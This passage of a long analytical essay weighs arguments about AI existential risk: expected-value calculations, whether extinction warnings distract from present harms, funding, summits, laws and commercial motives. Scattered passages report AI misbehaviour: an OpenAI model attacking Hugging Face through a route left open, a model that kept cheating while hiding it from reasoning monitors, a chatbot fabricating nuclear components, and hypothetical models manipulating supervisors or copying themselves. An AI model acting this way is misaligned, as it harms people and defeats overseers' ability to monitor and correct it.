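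Counting only people alive today can also be a reason to hurry. *Astronomical Waste* had noted that, on this view, existential risk is a very important concern but not an overriding one, and that faster technology might save people who would otherwise die of old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how much risk this could justify. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that to 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so even a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years.

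In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic feared that people would quote it as a general argument for speed. The reply was that the paper's moral view was only one part of a fuller view, not the one Bostrom would endorse all things considered. Still, the paper gives a reason to separate two policies that people often group together. Someone who cares only about present people has good reason to fund safety research, which need not delay anything, but much less reason to support a very long pause.

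### Thorstad's arithmetic

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* accepts the longtermists' moral premises but disputes their calculations. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century. A species with a 20 per cent risk per century lasts five centuries on average, so surviving this one is worth v/r, or 5v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. The benefit is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels.

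Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. A high risk makes it more urgent to save humanity now, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. The same absolute reduction, such as one percentage point, is worth less when the risk is higher.

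Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary. They think humanity is living through what Carl Sagan called the time of perils, in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous value of reducing existential risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculates that if the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the perils last 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make humanity that safe that quickly.

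He explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period by taking control of civilisation and managing the other risks. This case matters most to people worried about superintelligence, since many of them expect the outcome to settle humanity's future one way or the other. But to rely on it, they must also defend the claim that a superintelligence that doesn't kill us would keep us safe for a very long time.

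Without the time of perils, Thorstad's simple model refutes the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value, but reducing it may still be an excellent use of money. Suppose AI accounts for 5 percentage points of a total risk of 20 per cent a century. The imaginary $1 billion programme then lowers the total to 19.995 per cent, which is worth 0.00025v. If a century contains 10 billion lives, that equals 2.5 million lives, at $400 each. This is one two-thousandth of the 5 billion in the table above, but still ten times as cost-effective as mosquito nets.

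Thorstad (2023) adds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often overestimate how many people there will be. Fertility is below replacement level in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. If it settles at 1.66 births per woman, demographers calculate that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future people and a 5 per cent risk, the programme would be expected to save about 1.5 million future lives on top of the 400,000 present ones. Projecting birth rates over many centuries is very speculative, particularly if superintelligence is on the way, but so is assuming that humanity will fill the galaxy.

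Thorstad also objects to how Bostrom describes small reductions in risk. Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, if humanity could last another billion years. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century. People today may be able to make this century safer, but it is much less clear how they could make ten million centuries safer.

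### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The largest future populations in the longtermist argument come from scenarios that few people expect. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way adds so much to the expected number of future people that more likely futures hardly affect the total. Someone who always follows expected value would give up the certainty of saving a million people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion trillion. Many philosophers regard this as fanatical, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument may depend on how we should treat very small probabilities.

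Even if the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, the chance that a particular donation prevents it is tiny. Someone who pays $10,000 towards the imaginary programme has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of making the difference. One vote in a national election also has a tiny chance of changing the result, but few people conclude that countries shouldn't hold elections. A society can judge the whole programme, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and governments often require safety measures against risks of that size. The worry about fanaticism is therefore serious when the benefit includes trillions of speculative lives, but much less so when it includes only people now alive.

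### Can research lower the risk?

Greaves and MacAskill assume the first $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk. On Jones's main assumptions, $1 billion would remove only about one part in 84,000 of the risk, a reduction more than 800 times smaller. Both figures come from assumptions rather than measurements. Jones assumes there are no especially cheap opportunities, which seems too pessimistic for a small field. Greaves and MacAskill assume funders can recognise the best work in advance.

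Safety work could also do harm. The founders of the leading AI companies wanted to make AI safe but sped up the race to build it. Suppose the imaginary programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by a thousandth and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved falls from 400,000 to 80,000, and the cost per life saved rises to $12,500, which is more than it costs to save a life with nets.

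Greaves and MacAskill compare today's longtermists to imaginary medieval ones, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and would have missed the importance of science. They reply that people can act only on the evidence they have, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They add that a society unsure of what works can fund research to find out, or save its money until it knows more. Saving makes less sense if superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

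Anthropic's automated researchers showed that research already reduces specific failures in small models, which is the best evidence that it can help. But nobody can measure how much such work lowers the chance of extinction, so we can't use it to judge whether Jones's assumption or Greaves and MacAskill's is closer to the truth.

### What people are owed

Expected-value arguments add up benefits regardless of who receives them or why. Suppose a company's biased software unfairly rejects a woman for a job. The company owes her a remedy, even if the money could save more people if spent on AI safety. Thorstad mentions philosophers who similarly argue that duties to repair past wrongs come before duties to improve the far future.

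Others object to adding up small benefits across many people. The imaginary programme reduces each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 20,000. A person who will certainly die of malaria without help has a much stronger claim, and on some views no number of weak claims can outweigh a strong one. Applied strictly, such views would rule out many vaccines and road-safety measures, which also give large numbers of people a small reduction in risk. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any plausible moral theory must favour the greater total benefit when the stakes are high enough, but someone who rejects adding up benefits will also reject their way of measuring the stakes.

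The duty to repair a wrong usually falls on whoever committed it. That duty limits what an AI company may do with its money, but it doesn't determine how a foundation that harmed nobody should divide its grants between alignment research and work on discrimination. Justice can also be a reason to worry about superintelligence, because a company that builds a dangerous system exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to.

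### Is the work still neglected?

Greaves and MacAskill called AI safety "extremely neglected" in their paper and noted that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation focused on it, spent under $30 million a year. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than thirty times as much in 2026. AI companies also pay for a great deal of safety research, and governments now fund institutes that test models.

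Suppose each doubling of spending on AI safety buys the same amount of progress, so that a thirtyfold increase makes an extra dollar one-thirtieth as useful. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious numbers, the cost of saving a present life would rise from $12,500 to about $375,000. With a 5 per cent risk instead of 0.1 per cent, it would rise from $250 to $7,500, nearly twice the cost of saving a life with bed nets. A donor who counts only present people could therefore have had good reason to choose AI safety in 2020 but not now. A government that values a life at $10 million would still have ample reason to pay. The calculation may overstate today's cost, since an hour of work on today's models may achieve more than an hour did in 2020.

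Greaves and MacAskill wrote that neglectedness was "crucial" to their argument, and that they were unsure the argument would hold if the world already spent 10 per cent of its GDP on the best long-term projects. Present spending is far below that. But Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, which does not show that society should invest heavily in the far future. Giving AI safety the next billion dollars can be right even if giving it the next trillion would be wrong.

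Some parts of the field are also more neglected than others. Companies have little reason to fund research that might show they should stop building a product, or ways to prevent their own executives from using obedient AI to seize power, so a donor's money probably achieves more in these areas.

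## Does concern with existential risk crowd out present harms?

Legislators have limited time, foundations limited money and newspapers limited space, so giving more of these to superintelligence may leave less for fraud, biased software and surveillance. The distraction argument is that this is already happening. That claim is about cause and effect, so we can test it against what the public, funders and governments have done, without first settling whether superintelligence is dangerous.

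### What the critics say

The argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Three days later, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic images, but objected that it addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

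AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces part of a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The editorial also argued that this image lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other people out. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that concentrating on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

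Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how concern with extinction would distract from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Richards and colleagues think some research on extinction should continue, and object only to making it a global priority.

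The warnings from AI company staff in September 2026 revived the argument. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds it suspicious that executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But the warnings also followed a public resignation and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, which is a simpler explanation for their timing. Richard Seymour makes a similar charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, does too.

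In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that AI is already dangerous because it is unreliable and people trust it anyway, though he does not dismiss the danger from superintelligence. He gives an example reported by CNN. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and their aircraft had taken off before officials discovered the mistake. The example also shows that present harms and existential risks can overlap, since a war between two nuclear powers could threaten humanity's survival.

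### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write bills about AI that may exist one day.

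The second premise is that these effects would distract people from the harms AI does now. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk is a distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives in other industries have also dominated policy debates, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger of AI may lead people to notice others. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible.

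Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper's reasoning also doesn't rule out that talk of all-powerful machines added to the investment boom, even if ChatGPT caused most of it. Much of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't cover the effects of the much louder warnings of 2026.

### Do warnings of extinction make people worry less about bias?

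The best test of the argument concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

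Each participant read either five headlines with short introductions or none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. They came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

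The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
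| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
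| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the result just missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. The only clearly significant result of the seven was in the opposite direction. In every group, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

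The paper's title is a little stronger than these results, which show no consistent distraction rather than no distraction at all. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments provide little evidence about legislators, funders or editors. A participant can rate two dangers highly, but a committee with one free afternoon can hold a hearing on only one. The researchers also chose which headlines participants saw, so the experiments didn't test the critics' complaint that editors choose extinction stories over stories about biased software. Participants answered after reading five short items, so the results may not apply to people who have read about extinction for months.

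In response to the experiments, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", according to the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguished distraction in public opinion from distraction among groups that lobby governments, and thought neither had happened. He thought campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate. A commenter pointed out that the experiments did not test whether worry about present harms makes people care less about extinction.

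### Which messages move people to act

Extinction is also a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, a participant saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

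Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues place themselves within the AI safety community and want the public to demand laws against extreme risks, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate a machine takeover to their own lives. They propose campaigning on jobs and children instead, in the hope that the resulting laws will reduce extreme risks too.

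Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can change the ranking. For example, a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental-health theme. People may also not do what they say they would. Still, a subject that so few people find compelling is unlikely to distract the public from job losses. Critics could fairly reply that organisations waste effort by campaigning on it.

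### Attention after the spring of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on evidence that Erich Grunewald collected in late 2023. He found that after the pause letter and the statement on extinction made existential risk a popular subject that spring, Google searches for critics such as Gebru and Emily Bender, and for organisations working on present harms, stayed about level or rose. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

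Grunewald then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Changes of this size are modest, about enough to move a topic from an average week to one busier or quieter than 62 per cent of weeks.

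The model assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely. For example, a new product could lead people to search for both extinction and copyright. The search data go back to January 2022, but they cover only a few months after existential risk became a popular subject. The critics might also have gained more attention if nobody had been talking about extinction. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side, called each piece of evidence weak on its own. He came to think the dispute was unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would largely agree on how much attention each deserved. That is partly right, but someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent still needs to know whether pursuing a law to reduce it would mean giving up a law against discrimination.

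### Money

Funding for existential safety has grown greatly. The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. There is no equally complete list for present harms, but two large pledges indicate the scale. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, including rights, democracy and workers. In October 2025, a group of ten that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations pledged $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI.

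The second pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of Manifund's total for 2025 and about an eighteenth of its total for 2026. Comparing one group of donors with nearly a whole field exaggerates the difference. Universities, governments and civil rights organisations also pay for work on present harms, and Manifund's list includes some dollars twice. But private donors who give specifically to AI causes almost certainly give more to existential safety than to work on present harms.

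A smaller share is evidence of crowding out only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Most of it probably would not have. The largest donors to existential safety are technology billionaires influenced by effective altruism, while the main supporters of AI ethics are older foundations with programmes on civil rights and democracy. If Coefficient Giving spent less on AI safety, it would more likely spend the money on its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, than on addressing bias in hiring software.

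Grunewald's figures for individual organisations are consistent with this. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's institute received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. These are only a few grants, and the foundations may have planned the later ones before the public alarm about extinction.

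The OpenAI Foundation is an important exception to the separation between donors because it funds both kinds of work, and its managers could move money between them. Competition for staff may matter more. A graduate student interested in both deceptive models and discrimination can write only one thesis, and may find many more grants and jobs for work on deceptive models. If the student chooses that topic for this reason, donation figures would not show the loss to research on discrimination.

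### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Concern about existential risk had its greatest influence on diplomacy in November 2023, when the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the four discussions about risks covered misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities and loss of control over them. The fourth covered effects on society, including democracy and human rights. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

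The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could better deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison is reasonable for dangers that no country can handle alone, but some present harms also cross borders. American companies have paid workers in Kenya to read and label disturbing material for AI training, and neither country can easily regulate the whole arrangement.

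The emphasis did not last. The Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from its name and became the AI Action Summit. Its themes included work, culture and AI in the public interest. US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed the move away from existential risk for now, because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent, but it also urged policymakers to understand the threat before AI became more capable.

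India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. It organised the programme around "People, Planet and Progress", with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. If concern about extinction had kept present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received much more attention as that concern declined. They did receive some more, since governments in Paris and New Delhi discussed jobs, access and the environment. But much of the attention went to investment, such as the plans President Macron announced in Paris for €109 billion of investment in France.

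The United Kingdom also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This looks more like crowding out than anything at the summits, because a public body kept working on the most extreme risks and dropped a central concern of AI ethics. However, fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too. The government presented the change as a matter of national security and crime, and people worried about superintelligence had not asked it to drop bias.

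### What the laws cover

An opinion article in Scientific American accused AI companies of publishing research that served to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". If that had worked, we would expect governments to regulate extreme risks and neglect ordinary ones. The main regulatory measures vary a good deal in this respect.

| Measure | Extreme risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
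| President Biden's executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Developers report safety tests of the most powerful models | Bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Bans on some uses, and rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Little |
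| California's SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Little |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Little |
| Federal Trade Commission probe (2026) | Safety incidents and safeguards | Privacy and possible deception of consumers |

Biden's order is a strong counterexample to the distraction argument, because it came five months after the statement on extinction and still covered a long list of present harms. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, which was a loss for both sides. Both also opposed a 2025 attempt by Republicans in Congress to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed that proposal by 99 votes to 1, after groups concerned with child safety, civil rights and catastrophic risk all campaigned against it.

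The European Union's AI Act began with present harms. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, covered particular uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for these models after they became important, and kept the rules on hiring and policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, although the duties for the most capable models had already begun in August. Critics fear this order of events, but the Commission's reasons for the delay were unfinished technical standards and the burden on business.

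In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other synthetic content. Swoboda and colleagues use this as evidence that politicians had not neglected present harms. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto included the burden on California's companies and the bill's failure to cover risks from smaller, specialised models.

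In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, and a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. He vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, which he considered too broad. Judging by his decisions in both 2024 and 2025, bills on catastrophic risk and bills on present harms probably both fail when business strongly opposes them, although SB 53 and that veto alone could suggest that concern about catastrophe had prevailed at workers' expense.

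New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law will apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Nearly every company that sells hiring software is exempt, so the Act does little for job applicants, though existing laws against discrimination still apply to employers.

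Gebru also says, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that technology leaders market their systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". But in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Public alarm about dangerous models has therefore not stopped the commission from using its long-standing consumer-protection power over unfair and deceptive practices.

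*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a British House of Lords committee that called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee still thought a catastrophe could not be ruled out.

This evidence counts against the broad claim that concern about extinction has pushed present harms out of public policy, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. A legislator who spent a year on SB 1047 could have spent it on a bill about workplace surveillance, and the record does not show bills that were never written.

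### Where the two aims conflict

The LessWrong post on complementary worries argues that most measures against one kind of danger either help with the other or have no effect on it. Whistleblower protection, for example, covers an engineer who discovers a concealed data leak as well as one who discovers a model copying itself. The exceptions the post accepts are a fixed budget, which people have to divide, and quick remedies that work on present models but would fail on stronger ones.

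Swoboda and colleagues give an example of the budget problem. A company worried about present harms might have its researchers remove biased and abusive text from its training data, which could make its chatbot fairer. Someone worried about superintelligence may think this does nothing to stop a capable system from seeking power, and would rather have the same researchers study deception.

Open models pose a harder problem. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run, study or change the model. Outside researchers can test it for bias without the company's permission, and small firms can build products without depending on a few large companies. But the company can't take the weights back if someone discovers that the model helps with biological weapons or can act beyond human control. Richards and colleagues warn, however, that limits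 on open release could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A company could give approved researchers private access, which would help them test for bias but wouldn't address monopoly.

Companies face a similar choice when they train models to reason in writing. Suppose a model screening job applicants writes something prejudiced in its reasoning. Its developer could improve the visible reasoning by penalising such statements during training. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Safety researchers therefore want developers to leave the reasoning alone, so that it stays useful for detecting dangerous plans. A company that follows this advice may want to hide the raw reasoning from the public, as OpenAI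 did with its first reasoning model in 2024. An applicant would then find it harder to learn why the model rejected her.

Opposition to data centres can unite the two sides, though perhaps only temporarily. Many people oppose new data centres because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, and building fewer would also slow the development of more powerful AI. Andy Masley, who is worried about advanced AI but disputes many claims about its environmental harm, tentatively argues that the backlash could get more people thinking about AI but probably won't make it safer by itself. The two sides' aims diverge once a developer offers concessions, because a company that paid for its own power plant and recycled its cooling water could satisfy the neighbours and still train the same model.

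## Whose interests and ideas the framing serves

Some critics care more about who benefits from talk of superintelligence than about what it distracts from. They make three separate arguments, which need different evidence. The commercial critique is that warnings of doom earn money for AI companies or protect them, a claim that can be compared with what the companies sell and lobby for. The ideological critique is that the framing descends from eugenics and still carries some of its values. The critique about knowledge is that one small community, with its own forums and funders, both produces the case for existential risk and judges it.

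### The commercial critique

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He argues that executives who warn of extinction present themselves as humanity's guardians. A company that may be building humanity's last invention can also ask investors to overlook ordinary measures of profit, which he thinks explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Each company also has an excuse to hurry, because a less careful rival might build superintelligence first.

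O'Sullivan's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company was never about saving humanity. The episode shows that investors and staff could overrule a board whose job was to put the mission first, but not that the people who talked about the mission were pretending.

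The science writer Philip Ball makes a milder case. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers who raised the alarm in September, were sincere. But he suggests that alarm can still work as salesmanship, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect the next month, he argued that the public has let the industry "set the terms of debate". In his view, journalists assumed that the technology's makers must know best and hardly asked where their claims came from.

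Ball also objects to news reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it attacked Hugging Face. He cites Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A company looks less negligent if the public blames the machine. The model's behaviour is still of interest, though, because a safer model would not have used the route.

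Another version of the charge is that companies want regulation. Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading firms. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November proposals. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, points out that a coordinated slowdown would require the big companies to collude in a way that would otherwise be improper.

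Regulatory capture is a reasonable fear. A large company can afford outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than a small one can, and limiting the pace of the whole industry might preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is at or near the top. But the rules would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, and New York's law exempts smaller developers. Rules can also concentrate an industry without anyone planning it, so the objection doesn't depend on bad faith.

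The different versions of the charge don't fit together well. A warning that persuades governments to regulate frontier AI is a poor way to postpone regulation, unless a company wants strict rules for distant dangers and none for present ones. The lobbying record is also mixed. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta both opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that would have bound them, even though the companies held opposite views about the risk of extinction. Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year before, while Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was dismissing the danger.

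Some critics of the AI companies take the warnings seriously. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, for example, asks why private companies should have such power over the future at all.

### What Amodei said in 2013

In his October 2026 essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander calls the commercial stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

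Alexander supports the claim about outsiders with surveys of AI researchers, most of whom are academics, and with examples of people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Geoffrey Hinton fits the claim less well than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until 2023, though he left in order to speak freely. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so financial interests can evidently accompany either opinion.

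The best evidence about company leaders comes from a meeting on 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, joined Holden Karnofsky to question Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, about the institute's strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary with a 62-page edited transcript.

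Amodei was mostly a sceptic in that discussion. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to produce smiles, until it becomes powerful enough to fill the world with smiling faces instead. According to MIRI, Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failures implausible. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei reasoned that an AI able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what pleases them, so it seemed odd that its designers would give it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, and that its programmers would misunderstand because they had seen only that its behaviour worked in the past.

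Amodei suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might fail first because they misunderstood how it works, so safety and competence would partly go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but thought a working AI could still be unsafe. Amodei also expected that designers could greatly reduce the risk of an AI manipulating the people supervising it. The summary lists six disagreements in which Amodei took a side, and he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky in all of them.

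Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing world-ending AI years before he could profit from it, but wrong that he was giving "the exact same warnings". Amodei became more worried while he was building AI systems and growing rich from them. The transcript doesn't show whether he learned from what he saw or his interests changed what he was inclined to believe.

By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI organisations would cooperate. In a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company would raise money and win. Amodei was therefore interested in a coordinated slowdown well before 2026, which counts against the idea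 that he invented it to protect Anthropic's lead. But Alexander adds that Brockman's faction usually won, and this supports the critics who point to commercial motives.

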